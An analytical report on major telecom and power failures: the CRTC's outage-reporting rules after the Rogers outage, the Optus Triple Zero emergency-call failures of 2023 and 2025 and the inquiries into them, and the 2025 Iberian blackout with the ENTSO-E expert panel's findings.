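The November 2024 version explains the cause well enough for another engineer to avoid the mistake. Xona had advised Rogers to share the causes of its outages with other network operators. But the version leaves out the router vendors' names, much of the repair timeline and the share of 911 calls that got through. Rogers has an obvious commercial reason to withhold the names, and details of the repair might help an attacker. The case for withholding the 911 figure looks weaker, because that percentage reveals little about how the network works and the public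 needs it to judge how serious the outage's worst effect was.

### Outage reporting rules on hold

The minister quickly obtained an agreement from the carriers, the Memorandum of Understanding on Telecommunications Reliability, but it did not give the CRTC the notice it wanted. In its decision on outage reporting, the CRTC (2025) explained that notification under the agreement was voluntary, covered only some companies and applied only when they needed mutual assistance or emergency roaming.

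Since 8 March 2023, an interim rule has required every Canadian carrier to notify the CRTC within two hours of learning of a major outage and to report on it within 14 days. Rogers knew of its 2022 failure by 6:00, when it contacted its rivals. The rule would have required it to notify the CRTC by 8:00, more than three hours before it did.

The CRTC adopted permanent outage-reporting rules in September 2025. They cover outages that last at least 30 minutes and affect at least 600,000 user-minutes, or that cut off a remote, isolated or rural community. Carriers must notify the authorities within two hours and file a full report within 30 days of restoring service. Basic facts, including the area affected and the expected repair time, would be public, but carriers could file the cause and the number of users affected in confidence.

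These rules were due to take effect on 4 November 2025. In October, Rogers, Bell, Telus, Eastlink, Cogeco, Quebecor and SaskTel applied to change them, and the CRTC suspended the start date while it considered the application. Cartt.ca's *CRTC delays implementation date for new outage reporting requirements* reported that the interim rule stayed in force. The companies estimated that they would have to report more than 1,000 outages. They want a threshold of 50,000 users for one hour, or else 1.8 million user-minutes, and nine months to prepare. In March 2026 the CRTC asked each of them how many of its outages in 2024 and 2025 would have met the new threshold.

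The CRTC does not appear to have ruled since. Its guide, *Notification of major service outages*, sets out the 2025 requirements without mentioning the suspension, so a reader could easily think they were already in force. In October 2026 the CRTC began reviewing which reports carriers could stop filing, but it excluded major outages, according to *CRTC Extends Deadline to Weigh In on Telecom Reporting Cuts* (Blake, 2026).

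The CRTC is also considering refunds and clearer information for customers during outages. It was still working on this in May 2026, when Morin (2026, *Telecom and Broadcasting*) refused a request to add the carriers' answers about how often outages happen, saying this would delay a decision. In September the CRTC agreed to help pay for backup connections in communities that a single damaged line can cut off (Blake, 2026, *CRTC to Fund Backup Connections to Help Prevent Internet Outages*).

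### The unfinished split

Rogers was still working on the promised separation of its wireless and wired cores when Xona wrote its report. In July 2024 the CRTC gave the company a year to report on its progress. Rogers did so in July 2025 and said its work on the core would continue in 2026, so the CRTC asked for another report by 10 July 2026. Rogers filed it on that date. Its entry in the CRTC's list of filings describes the measures Xona recommended as still working, but does not show whether the separation is complete.

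## The Optus emergency-call failures of 2023 and 2025

Optus lost its network across Australia on 8 November 2023, sixteen months after the Rogers outage in Canada. A routine software upgrade triggered a safety preset in its routers, according to iTnews' *Optus' 13-hour outage in 2025 lands it back in court*, and some customers had no service for as long as 12 hours. The failure affected about 10 million customers and 400,000 businesses (Davis, 2024, *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability*). Hospitals and schools lost their connections, and thousands of small businesses could not take card payments (The Conversation, *A major shakeup*).

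### Counting the failed calls

When an operator's towers lose contact with its core network, the operator should turn off their signals so that phones switch to a rival's network for emergency calls. Engineers call this wilting. Optus's 3G towers did not wilt, and the Australian Government's *Improving the governance and performance of Triple Zero* gives this as the main cause of the emergency-call problems. Phones stayed connected to Optus's network, as they had stayed connected to Rogers's in 2022.

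Optus first told the Senate committee that 228 emergency calls had failed and that it had made a welfare check on each caller to find out whether they were safe. It raised the figure twice, the second time to 2,697, in a letter from the interim chief executive on 24 January 2024. According to the Senate Environment and Communications References Committee's *Committee views and recommendations*, Optus said it had reached this number after an internal audit in late November, about two months before the letter. The senators worried that for an extended period Optus had not known whether nearly 2,500 callers were safe.

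ACMA, the telecoms regulator, later put the number of people without access at 2,145 and found that Optus had failed to make 369 welfare checks (ACMA's *Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024)). ACMA counted people and Optus counted calls, so their totals may not conflict. But Optus's first count was less than a tenth of its last, and the committee then recommended that ACMA review Optus's error checking and audits.

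### Two inquiries that left out the technical cause

On 9 November 2023, the day after the outage, the Senate called an inquiry and the government announced a review by Richard Bean, a former deputy chair of ACMA. The government excluded the technical cause of the outage from Bean's review, and the senators also treated it as outside the scope of their inquiry. Both inquiries therefore concentrated on related issues, such as how Optus had communicated and who was responsible for Triple Zero as a whole.

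Bean delivered his report in March 2024. "No single body could see the whole picture," he wrote, as quoted in ABC's *Telcos to be forced to share real-time outage information* (2024). Telstra, officially the Emergency Call Person, answers all Triple Zero calls and passes them to the emergency services. It told senators that Triple Zero had operated as normal that day, which was true from its side because the failed calls never reached it.

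Bean's 18 recommendations reached well beyond Optus. The Australian Government (2024) agreed to all of them, and their main demands were these:

- Every carrier should wilt its towers when they lose the core, and test the whole emergency-call system every six months, including how all known phones behave during an outage. It should share live outage data with the emergency services. After a major outage it should report the causes to ACMA and the communications department, with a plan to prevent another. No rule had required carriers to notify ACMA of outages at all.
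- Telstra's contract to run the answering service should come under review.
- The government should create a custodian to oversee Triple Zero from end to end, coordinate its own response to outages from one point and review all the relevant law.
- Customers should get specific information during outages, and a standard form of compensation afterwards.

The Senate committee's report of September 2024 made seven recommendations and concentrated on how Optus had treated the public. The chief executive, Kelly Bayer Rosmarin, gave her first interview at 10:40am, more than six hours after the outage began. Until then Optus had relied on social media and press statements, which many of its customers could not see. The committee called Optus's offer of extra data disingenuous and objected to the company's remark that the loss of service was worth only A$1 to A$2 a day. It also noted that Optus had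 communicated badly after criminals stole customer data in 2022, and concluded that the company was not learning from its incidents.

The senators also criticized ACMA because its investigation of Optus was still open ten months after the outage, with no date for its findings. They told ACMA to publish the findings as soon as possible, and it announced the result that November. Optus companies paid more than A$12 million in penalties, and ACMA's chair, Nerida O'Loughlin, said the outage should have been preventable.

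Bayer Rosmarin resigned less than two weeks after the 2023 outage, having admitted that Optus had no contingency plan for a failure of that kind, according to Information Age's *Push to overhaul telco emergency measures*. Stephen Rue became chief executive in 2024.

### Reforms not yet in force

In October 2025, after emergency calls on Optus had failed again, James Chisholm, a senior official in the communications department, told senators that 13 of Bean's 18 recommendations were complete and the other five well under way (Chisholm, in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*). Industry was responsible for four of those five.

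Several of the finished reforms had not taken effect by the time of the second failure. New rules on wilting, outage reporting and live data were made in April 2025 but applied only from 1 November, six weeks after it. The Triple Zero Custodian had existed inside the department since March 2025 but had no legal powers. On 10 September 2025 it asked Optus and four other companies how they notified others of outages, made welfare checks and rehearsed for failures. Eight days later, Optus's emergency calls stopped working. Australia had written much of its advice into law, whereas the advice that followed the 2011 freeze in Texas had no legal force.

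An earlier start probably would not have prevented the second failure. Ordinary calls kept working that day, so nothing triggered the towers to wilt. But six-monthly testing might have revealed how long phones took to find another network, and stricter reporting might have involved the government sooner.

### The firewall upgrade of 18 September 2025

Optus had contracted some of its network operations to the equipment maker Nokia. Soon after midnight on 18 September, Nokia engineers were upgrading the software on an Optus firewall, a device that filters network traffic. *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, reconstructs the night from the review that Optus later commissioned.

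The programme covered 18 firewalls, and the first 15 upgrades had succeeded. For the sixteenth, Nokia chose a procedure from 2022 that did not include diverting traffic to another firewall. Three Nokia engineers reviewed the choice and did not notice the omission. In the previous six upgrades of the same kind, staff had left the firewall in service without problems. This time a network engineer had doubts about the procedure and isolated the firewall as a precaution. This caused the failure, because ordinary calls found another route automatically but emergency calls did not.

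Optus was partly responsible for the mistake because it had given Nokia incorrect instructions, RNZ reported. The change was rated "no impact", and the equipment inventory listed the firewall as low-risk. Rogers had also let a dangerous change through with a low risk rating.

The outage lasted almost 14 hours, and there were several chances to notice it:

- Alerts went off at both Nokia and Optus during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers assumed the upgrade had set off a false alarm. Optus's engineers opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the two were connected, but nobody investigated further.
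- The engineers who checked the finished work did not see that more calls were failing.
- Optus monitored Triple Zero calls only as a national total, which hid a failure confined to South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales.
- Customers told Optus that they could not get through, as did the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman, which handles complaints about phone companies. According to Chisholm, Optus did not escalate these warnings or act on them at once.
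- Telstra saw nothing odd at the answering service. It told senators that neither the drop in calls from Optus's network nor the extra calls arriving through other networks had been large enough to notice, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*.

During the outage, 605 people called Triple Zero through the affected part of the network, and 455 of the calls appear not to have connected (The Point).

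### Why phones did not switch networks

Australian rules require phones to "camp on" to any available network when their own cannot carry an emergency call. Only 66 of the 605 callers got through this way. Kerry Schott, who led the review for Optus, found that camping on could take 40 to 60 seconds. Callers hear silence while they wait. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reported a suspicion that many hung up before the phone had finished camping on.

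Rue told senators that the network had been in a "very unusual" partial state. Camping on usually works when a network is fully down, but this time some phones kept searching for Optus before they tried a rival (TelSoc's *CommsDay Story of the Week* (2026)). Such a state may be less unusual than he suggested, since Rogers customers in 2022 and Optus customers in 2023 had also been stuck on partly working networks.

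Schott found one clear difference between Optus and the other carriers, in the timer that controls how long an emergency call keeps trying to connect. Optus's was set to 10 seconds, while other carriers' settings may range from 150 to 600. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds because of an earlier emergency-call problem, when the regulator was concerned that some Google Pixel phones could not reconnect after a failed call. It has since restored the old setting. How much the timer contributed is unclear, because calls from the same phone model succeeded for some callers and failed for others. Schott called this "puzzling" (Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*).

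### A day's delay in telling the government

Optus (2025) first emailed the department at 2:45pm on 18 September to say that some customers in South Australia and Western Australia were having trouble with Triple Zero. Seven minutes later it emailed again to say that service was back to normal and that "10 calls may have been impacted". Both emails went to an old address. The following Monday, an official asked Optus to use the new address, which the department said it had already supplied.

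The department learned the true scale at about 3:30pm on 19 September, from ACMA and then from Optus, almost 25 hours after the first email. The minister, Anika Wells, told parliament that she had heard of the outage only that day, according to SBS's *Optus sent triple-zero outage notification to the wrong email address, department says*.

Part of the delay was technical. The failed calls had never reached Optus's core emergency systems, so staff had to find them in data from deeper in the network. That search took about 12 hours, which explains perhaps half the wait but not why Optus gave a figure of 10 before it had the data. Its first count in 2023 had been too low by a factor of more than ten, so the company had reason to warn that the new figure might rise sharply.

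Sources also differ on how many deaths were connected with the outage. Chisholm told senators in October 2025 that there were three. In December 2025, Information Age reported that the figure had started at four, but that police had since told Optus only two were linked. In July 2026 iTnews still gave four, while Information Age's *Optus faces $250m Triple Zero lawsuit* (2026) gave two. Two is the best-supported number for now because it comes from the police, but The Point reported in September 2026 that coroners were still investigating.

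### The Senate's terms of reference

By the end of September 2025 two investigations were under way. Wells announced ACMA's on 20 September, and four days later the Optus board appointed Schott, a former director of the national broadband company NBN Co, to lead the other. ACMA's investigation already covered more than the firewall. O'Loughlin said it would consider whether Optus had invested enough in its network, according to a briefing the Department of Infrastructure released.

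The Senate's inquiry followed on 28 October. Its terms of reference have 15 items, and only one concerns the original fault.

| Item | What the committee had to examine | Direction of widening |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | The cause of the outage, including why camping on failed | None: the original fault |
| 1.2 | The role of the minister and the government in protecting Triple Zero | To government |
| 1.3 | The effect on customers, including the deaths | Down |
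| 1.4 | Optus's response, its compliance with the rules, the changes it made and its compensation | Up and down |
| 1.5 | The timeline, including when the government knew and how it, the minister and ACMA responded | To government and regulators |
| 1.6 | The responsibilities of Singtel, Optus's parent company | Up |
| 2 | Other recent Triple Zero outages, and how companies and officials responded | Back and across |
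| 3.1 | The part played by the minister, ACMA and the government in keeping Triple Zero reliable, including the enforcement of camping on | To government and regulators |
| 3.2 | Steps to keep essential services running in an outage and to support the people affected | Down |
| 3.3 | Whether law, regulation and policy are adequate | Out |
| 3.4 | Whether federal oversight of critical telecoms infrastructure is fit for purpose | To government and regulators |
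| 4 | Whether anyone had carried out the recommendations of the Bean Review and the 2024 Senate report | Back, and to government |
| 5 | The limits on roaming between carriers, especially in regional areas | Across and out |
| 6 | Whether the government's contracts with Optus were appropriate, especially since the 2023 outage | To government |
| 7 | Any other related matters | Open |

Four of the items name the minister, partly for political reasons. Sarah Henderson, the opposition's communications spokesperson, said the minister "must agree to appear" (Henderson, in *Senate inquiry to uncover the truth on catastrophic Optus Triple Zero outage*). An opposition senator gains more from embarrassing a minister than from learning about a firewall. But the committee also had good reason to ask, because the government had accepted 18 recommendations and some of the resulting rules were not yet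 in force.

Item 6 concerns the government's role as an Optus customer. If Optus had kept its public contracts after a failure that endangered callers, senators could ask whether the government had used its buying power to demand improvements.

The 2025 inquiry put the cause first, whereas both inquiries into the 2023 outage had left it out. In its 2024 report, the committee had thought the exact problem unlikely to recur because the 3G towers that phones had stayed connected to were about to shut down. It was right about the towers, but a partly failed network could still prevent phones from moving to another.

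The committee called more kinds of witnesses as its questions widened. Optus executives and O'Loughlin appeared in November 2025. The December list included the chief executives of Telstra and TPG, the third national mobile carrier, as well as Samsung and the consumer group ACCAN, according to iTnews' *Labor orders comprehensive review of triple zero legislation*. For February 2026 the committee called Singtel, Apple, Google and the New South Wales ambulance service (AAP's *Optus to outline changes in triple-zero outage probe* (2026)). The phone makers were included because camping on depends on how the handset behaves as well as the network.

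In March the senators turned their criticism to the regulator, ACMA. The chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, said ambulance services had told ACMA about a TPG customer who died after failing to reach Triple Zero, and that ACMA had not asked TPG about it. In the Greens' *ACMA asleep at the wheel. Again* (2026), she called the relationship between the regulator and the companies "far too cosy". Hanson-Young's party is neither in government nor the main opposition, so she had no minister from her own party to protect.

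### The Schott review

Optus published Schott's report on 18 December 2025 and accepted all 21 recommendations. They included:

- better risk management;
- a faster return of the network operations centre to Australia;
- exercises in handling incidents;
- a warning to customers that a phone may take 40 to 60 seconds to camp on.

Schott also suggested that Optus consider working with Nokia as a partner on complex matters, because the relationship had been purely transactional. She favoured a small team trained to adapt during an incident over a thick manual covering every scenario.

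Optus commissioned the review, and critics said it let the company's leaders off. Schott blamed the failure on "a lack of care about a critical service" and listed ten mistakes by engineers. She also wrote that calls to replace the chief executive "are not helpful" at the start of a large programme of change (quoted in The Nightly's *Optus triple-0 failure*). On the day of publication the chairman, John Arthur, promised penalties for individuals, up to dismissal in some cases, but did not say who would face them. James Perkins of the Communication Workers Union replied that "those at the top need to be held accountable". The World Socialist Web Site (2025) said the main issue was the running of public infrastructure for private profit, and that the report buried it.

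Surfing Complexity argued that Schott judged the engineers without finding out how they normally worked. She did not explain why Nokia chose the 2022 procedure, or why three reviewers found it acceptable. The engineer who carried out the upgrade followed the approved procedure exactly, and Schott counted this as one of the ten mistakes. The post argued that the review would not help Optus prevent another failure, because it identified careless people without examining the conditions they worked in. The post overstates its case when it says that none of the ten mistakes involved departing from a process, since some engineers missed the meetings meant to assess the work. But its main point seems right, because "lack of care" does not explain why three people missed the same thing.

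The charge that Schott spared management is only partly fair. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* reports that she found Optus had lost effective control of its network operations after sending critical work offshore. Outsourcing is a decision for executives, and her recommendations on risk and contracts are addressed to the people who run the company. Optus also could not control how others used her work once it was finished. She was the first witness at the February hearing, and the committee later wrote that it was "particularly alarmed" by her evidence of a culture of carelessness. Arthur told the same hearing that he had been shocked to learn how far staff had ignored the company's risk processes.

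Optus made several changes relevant to what went wrong. By February 2026 it was making about 2,000 test calls a day to Triple Zero and monitoring them by small region, so that local failures would no longer be lost in a national total. It had cut the time to find failed callers from about 12 hours to about 90 minutes, and was testing a system to text them automatically. It was also moving its network operations from Chennai back to Australia, along with about 300 call-centre jobs, nearly 100 of which had already moved. Rue said the company had decided before the outage to move the operations centre, so the inquiries can at most have sped up the move.

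### The Triple Zero Custodian and new duties

Parliament gave the Custodian its legal powers quickly. The government introduced the bill on 7 October 2025, both houses had passed it by 28 October, and it took effect three days later. The Custodian can now obtain information and ask for companies to be given directions, even before anything has failed. The law also raised the maximum penalty for breaking the emergency-call rules.

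The Triple Zero Custodian's *Progress Report* (2026) lists what it asked for in the ten weeks after the outage:

- From Optus, its policies for responding to outages, covering notification, welfare checks and recovery, and the tests it runs before changing its systems. At the Custodian's request ACMA issued this as a formal direction on 14 November, and Optus answered on 28 November.
- From Telstra, Optus, TPG, NBN Co and the network company Vocus, an account of how they handle Triple Zero calls that drop out.
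- From Optus, Telstra and TPG, answers to further questions about the information they had supplied in September.

Only Optus received a formal direction, the first the Custodian had requested (ACMA, *Action on telco consumer protections*, 2026). But within two months of the outage, its competitors also had to explain their own procedures, though they had no part in it.

The Custodian used their answers to draft a protocol for notifying others when Triple Zero calls fail, and gave it to the carriers in December. These failures can involve few calls. In September, a few hundred calls failed over 14 hours, and Telstra could not see them. A carrier that waits for a mass outage before it tells anyone may not report a fault that affects only emergency calls.

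On 8 December, Wells also directed ACMA to write rules requiring phone companies to keep public registers of their outages, with the rules due by 31 March 2026 and the registers by 30 June. In Canada, the CRTC's permanent reporting rules were already on hold.

The Bean Review also led to other measures. ACMA registered a code that requires testing of phones and networks, and a new centre at the University of Technology Sydney began its first round of phone tests on 5 November 2025. In October, the department ran a simulated outage with more than 130 people from phone companies, emergency services and governments. The Custodian was still collecting information on welfare checks in early 2026, more than two years after Optus first failed to make them all.

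### The court case and the Senate's final report

On 30 July 2026, ten months after it began investigating, ACMA took Optus Mobile to the Federal Court. It alleges 1,005 breaches in total of two legal duties, to give callers access to the emergency service and to make sure their calls reached it. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per breach, so the total could in theory reach a little over A$251 million, about 20 times what Optus paid for the 2023 failures. Courts seldom impose penalties near the maximum. The higher maximum in the Custodian law came into force too late to apply to this case.

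ACMA (2026) said it went to court partly because a second major outage had happened so soon after the first. For the 2023 failure it had issued infringement notices, which Optus could pay without a trial. The 2023 failure therefore changed how ACMA dealt with the 2025 one, as well as the questions it asked. ACMA promised in October 2025 to publish its findings, but it now says it will make no further comment while the matter is before the court. Optus (2026) said it was reviewing the allegations and would respond in due course.

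The Senate committee was to report by 30 March 2026, but it postponed its report several times as new outages occurred, including Telstra's in July. The final version came out in September and runs to nearly 300 pages. It covers eight failures between 2018 and July 2026, and Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra's hands* (2026) sets out its 11 recommendations. They include:

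- a public body to take over the answering service that Telstra and its predecessor have run since 1961, with a way to contact Triple Zero by text;
- compulsory roaming between mobile networks;
- reliability standards for phone companies, with substantial civil penalties;
- automatic compensation for customers;
- a review of how companies make welfare checks;
- an independent inquiry into ACMA's role as the regulator of Triple Zero.

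The inquiry began with an Optus firewall but ended by recommending that the government consider taking a service away from Telstra. Telstra had not caused the 2025 failure, and its answering service had worked throughout.

Hanson-Young called ACMA "more of a lap dog than a watchdog". The committee faulted ACMA's slow and opaque investigations, but also its weak powers to gather information, which parliament sets.

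The main proposals are contested. Senators from both Labor and the opposition Coalition resisted compulsory roaming. The Coalition senators wanted to wait for the competition regulator to finish its inquiry into mobile services. Henderson, who had pressed for the Senate inquiry, opposed a new public body and argued that more bureaucracy would not fix the underlying infrastructure (4BC's *Bureaucracy won't save lives* (2026)), but she supported a major independent review of the telecoms industry.

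Optus had another outage while the committee was finishing its report. On 11 September 2026, a fault disrupted voice calls in three states for 76 minutes (The Straits Times, *Singtel-owned Optus apologises for outage that disrupted emergency calls in Australia*, 2026) and blocked 46 emergency calls (Information Age, *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls*, 2026). Optus apologised the next day, and the government began investigating again.

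## The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal

The electricity grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. More than 50 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026). It was Europe's worst blackout in more than 20 years, and the first there caused by excessive voltage.

Several inquiries followed the blackout. The European expert panel had to explain the failure without assigning blame, but Spain's government, parliament and energy regulator could all ask who was at fault.

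### How rising voltage disconnected power stations

Grid operators have to keep voltage, the electrical pressure that pushes current through a line, within a range. Most of Europe keeps its largest lines, rated at 400 kilovolts (kV), between 380 and 420 kV, but Spanish rules allowed up to 435 kV for short periods. Power stations have devices that disconnect them when the voltage gets too high, and Spanish stations had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Stations could therefore disconnect at or just above the highest voltage the rules allowed.

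Operators control voltage through reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the equipment on it without doing useful work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. Power stations can do both. Operators can also connect shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Lines that carry little current raise the voltage.

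Under Spanish rules, conventional power stations were expected to adjust their reactive power to the needs of the grid. Wind and solar plants only had to keep their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. When a solar farm halved its output, it also halved the reactive power it absorbed, which raised the voltage even if the grid could not handle the increase. A plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power altogether, which raised the voltage further and caused the next plant to disconnect.

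### The sequence on 28 April

The voltage in Spain began to vary noticeably around 10:30. Shortly after noon the grid oscillated twice, with power, voltage and frequency swinging up and down for several minutes. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage. Spain's operator, Red Eléctrica, had also disconnected some shunt reactors while the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 about 58% of its reactor capacity was connected, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Staff had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time.

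| Time | What happened | Megawatts |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Large wind and solar plants reduced their output | About 500 |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar plants disconnected or cut their output | 208 |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Local networks drew more power, partly because rooftop solar panels had switched off | About 317 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected several plants | 355 |
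| 12:33:16 | Solar plants at two substations near Badajoz disconnected | 727 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnected in five provinces | 928 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to Morocco and France disconnected | |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected and the grid collapsed | |

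Spain lost more than 2,500 megawatts in 78 seconds, not counting the first 500 megawatts, which plants lost while staying connected. No power station in Portugal had disconnected by then.

*Six months after the Iberian blackout* (Modern Power Systems, 2025) reports that when the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV. This was within the normal European range. The protection reacted to the voltage on the transformer's other side, where several plants shared a connection. The grid operator's readings would not have shown that the cascade was about to start.

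The emergency systems in both countries automatically disconnected customers, as designed. But they were built for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency, and could not stop a cascade that started with high voltage.

### The European expert panel

European Union rules class a blackout as a scale 3 incident, so an expert panel must find the root causes and make recommendations. The ENTSO-E panel first met on 12 May 2025 and held its sixteenth and last listed meeting on 16 March 2026. Its 49 members included staff from grid operators, regional coordination centres, national regulators and ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. The rules require chairs from operators that the incident did not affect, so Klaus Kaschnitz of Austria's APG and Richárd Balog of Hungary's MAVIR led the panel.

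The rule on chairs gave the panel some independence, but the affected operators also had seats on it. Spain's energy and competition regulator, the Comisión Nacional de los Mercados y la Competencia (CNMC), had three seats while running its own investigation of the same companies. The blackout's classification also triggered a separate investigation by Europe's regional coordination centres, according to TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout*.

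The 262-page factual report came out on 3 October 2025. The 472-page final report, which covers the causes and recommendations, followed on 20 March 2026.

### Late, missing and withheld data

The grid operators had a legal duty to report data to the panel, but much of what it needed belonged to others. It asked for:

- high-speed recordings of voltage and frequency from the transmission grids;
- fault recordings from power stations, showing when and why each one disconnected;
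- measurements of the reactive power that large generators had provided, to compare with what the operator had asked of them;
- data from distribution companies, which run the local networks;
- information on how rooftop solar panels had behaved.

Collecting the data took five months and about 150 formal requests, according to Lusa's *Portugal* (2025). heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations* reports that the panel ended up with more than 300 gigabytes. Portugal and France sent their data on time, but several Spanish distribution and generating companies did not.

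On 28 May 2025 ENTSO-E wrote to Spain's energy minister, Sara Aagesen, that generators and distribution companies were reluctant to share data and cited confidentiality duties (*Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout*, 2025). It asked for her help, promised to keep the data strictly confidential, and offered to take them from the government's own investigation. Three weeks later the government published a report that drew on data from all the relevant companies in Spain, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Will review the reports on the 28th April blackout* (2025). The companies seem to have given their own government data that they hesitated to give a European body. ENTSO-E's expert panel was still collecting data in August, and the delay had already forced it to drop its first, more ambitious timetable (ENTSO-E's *28 April blackout in Spain and Portugal*,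 2025).

The companies cited only confidentiality, but fear of penalties may also have played a part. The CNMC had warned in May that it might impose large fines if it found serious violations, according to Ara's *The CNMC warns that it may impose multimillion dollar fines*, and three of its staff sat on the panel.

The panel could not get some data because nobody had recorded them. Owners of plants that disconnected before the collapse all said they had no fault recordings, so the panel could not establish why those plants had disconnected. Distribution companies had no production data for generators below 1 megawatt, which are mostly rooftop solar. Two makers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, volunteered combined data from their own equipment, according to pv magazine. The data showed rooftop systems switching off as the voltage on the main grid rose. One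 of the panel's findings depended on these data, which the companies had no obligation to provide.

As in 2003, the clocks didn't always match, and the panel warned that its list of events might be incomplete. Paul McArdle, an Australian energy analyst, has questioned how complete the panel's account of the causes can be (WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026)). His doubt is fair for individual disconnections but matters less for the main explanation, because the panel could test that in simulations.

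The companies described the process more favorably. Red Eléctrica (2025) said it had answered the panel's requests promptly, and DSO Entity (2026), the distribution companies' association, welcomed "constructive exchanges" between transmission and distribution operators.

### What the panel found and recommended

In the simulations, the cascade would not have happened if Spain had kept more reactive power capacity in reserve. The panel didn't sort the weaknesses it found by who was responsible, but most of them suggest that someone could have acted earlier.

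| Weakness | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|
| The permitted voltage came too close to the level at which plants disconnect | Those who set the Spanish rules |
| Wind and solar plants did not respond to voltage | Those who set the Spanish rules |
| Some conventional generators provided less voltage control than the rules required, at no cost to themselves | Plant owners and the regulator |
| Staff had to connect shunt reactors by hand | Red Eléctrica |
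| Protective devices at many plants disconnected them too early or without a delay | Plant owners, and the grid operators that could have checked |
| Nobody could monitor or control rooftop solar | Inverter makers, distribution companies and those who set the rules |

News outlets count 21 or 22 recommendations, depending on how they treat two that amend earlier advice. The panel had found that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 grid failure in south-east Europe, so it revised two recommendations from that inquiry. The main ones for Spain and the rest of Europe were to:

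- have generators, including wind and solar plants, respond to voltage wherever possible;
- switch shunt reactors automatically;
- keep to 380–420 kV in Spain;
- check the protection settings of power stations, and look into every unexpected disconnection even when it does no harm;
- make small solar systems able to stay connected through brief spells of high voltage;
- test every three years whether power stations can restart a dead grid;
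- give grid operators and key generators at least 24 hours of voice communication that doesn't depend on public phone networks;
- agree permanent rules for sharing data, so that investigators don't have to negotiate with each company's lawyers after a blackout.

The panel also told national regulators to check that their rules work and to use penalties and financial incentives to enforce them. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor them. After the 2003 blackout, the US and Canadian governments extended their task force so that it could monitor its recommendations.

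### Red Eléctrica and the generators blame each other

The Spanish government published its report on 17 June 2025, seven weeks after the blackout. It found several causes and faulted Red Eléctrica's planning, according to Agence Europe's *Blackout on Iberian Peninsula*. The next day Red Eléctrica (2025) released an analysis that the grid rules called for. The company said it had planned the day as usual, "always assuming that all groups [generating units] comply" with their obligations, and it blamed plants that had not controlled the voltage as required.

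The large utilities blame Red Eléctrica. Their association, Aelec, represents companies that own many of those plants. In June 2026 its president, Marina Serrano, said that Red Eléctrica had run the grid that day with the least synchronous generation of the year, according to Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026). Synchronous generators are the heavy machines in gas, nuclear and hydroelectric plants that spin in step with the grid. Serrano added that the operator had ignored repeated warnings of a structural weakness in voltage control.

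Much of the dispute is about one power station in Andalusia. On the evening of 27 April its owner declared it unavailable, although it was scheduled to run all the next day. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight. On the morning of the blackout Red Eléctrica checked the grid's security and decided it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day, according to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025). The utilities see this as thin planning. Red Eléctrica replies that more than 40 conventional units of over 30 megawatts were connected between 12:00 and 13:00, all required to control voltage.

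The panel's findings support part of each side's case. Some conventional plants did provide less than the rules required. But plants only had to meet their target 75% of the time, so one could miss it at 12:32 and still comply. Even with full compliance, an operator can't count on every plant at any given minute. Red Eléctrica also couldn't connect its own reactors quickly enough. It still denied any wrongdoing after the final report came out, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026).

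### Renewable energy and nuclear closures

Spain gets much of its electricity from wind and sun, and its left-wing government plans to close the country's nuclear plants. According to The Citizen's *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (2026), the blackout gave opponents of both policies an argument. They could point out that solar output was high at the time and that the first plants to disconnect were wind and solar.

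Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, said in October 2025 that Spain's reliance on renewables had played no role in the blackout, as The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage* reported. In March 2026 he said the problem had been voltage control. Kaschnitz argued that any kind of generator can help control voltage if it meets the technical requirements.

Many people blamed a lack of inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning turbines to slow changes in the grid's frequency. Solar panels have no spinning parts, so they normally provide none. The panel tested this explanation and found that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of sync with the European grid even with much higher inertia. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, cites this finding against "armchair engineers".

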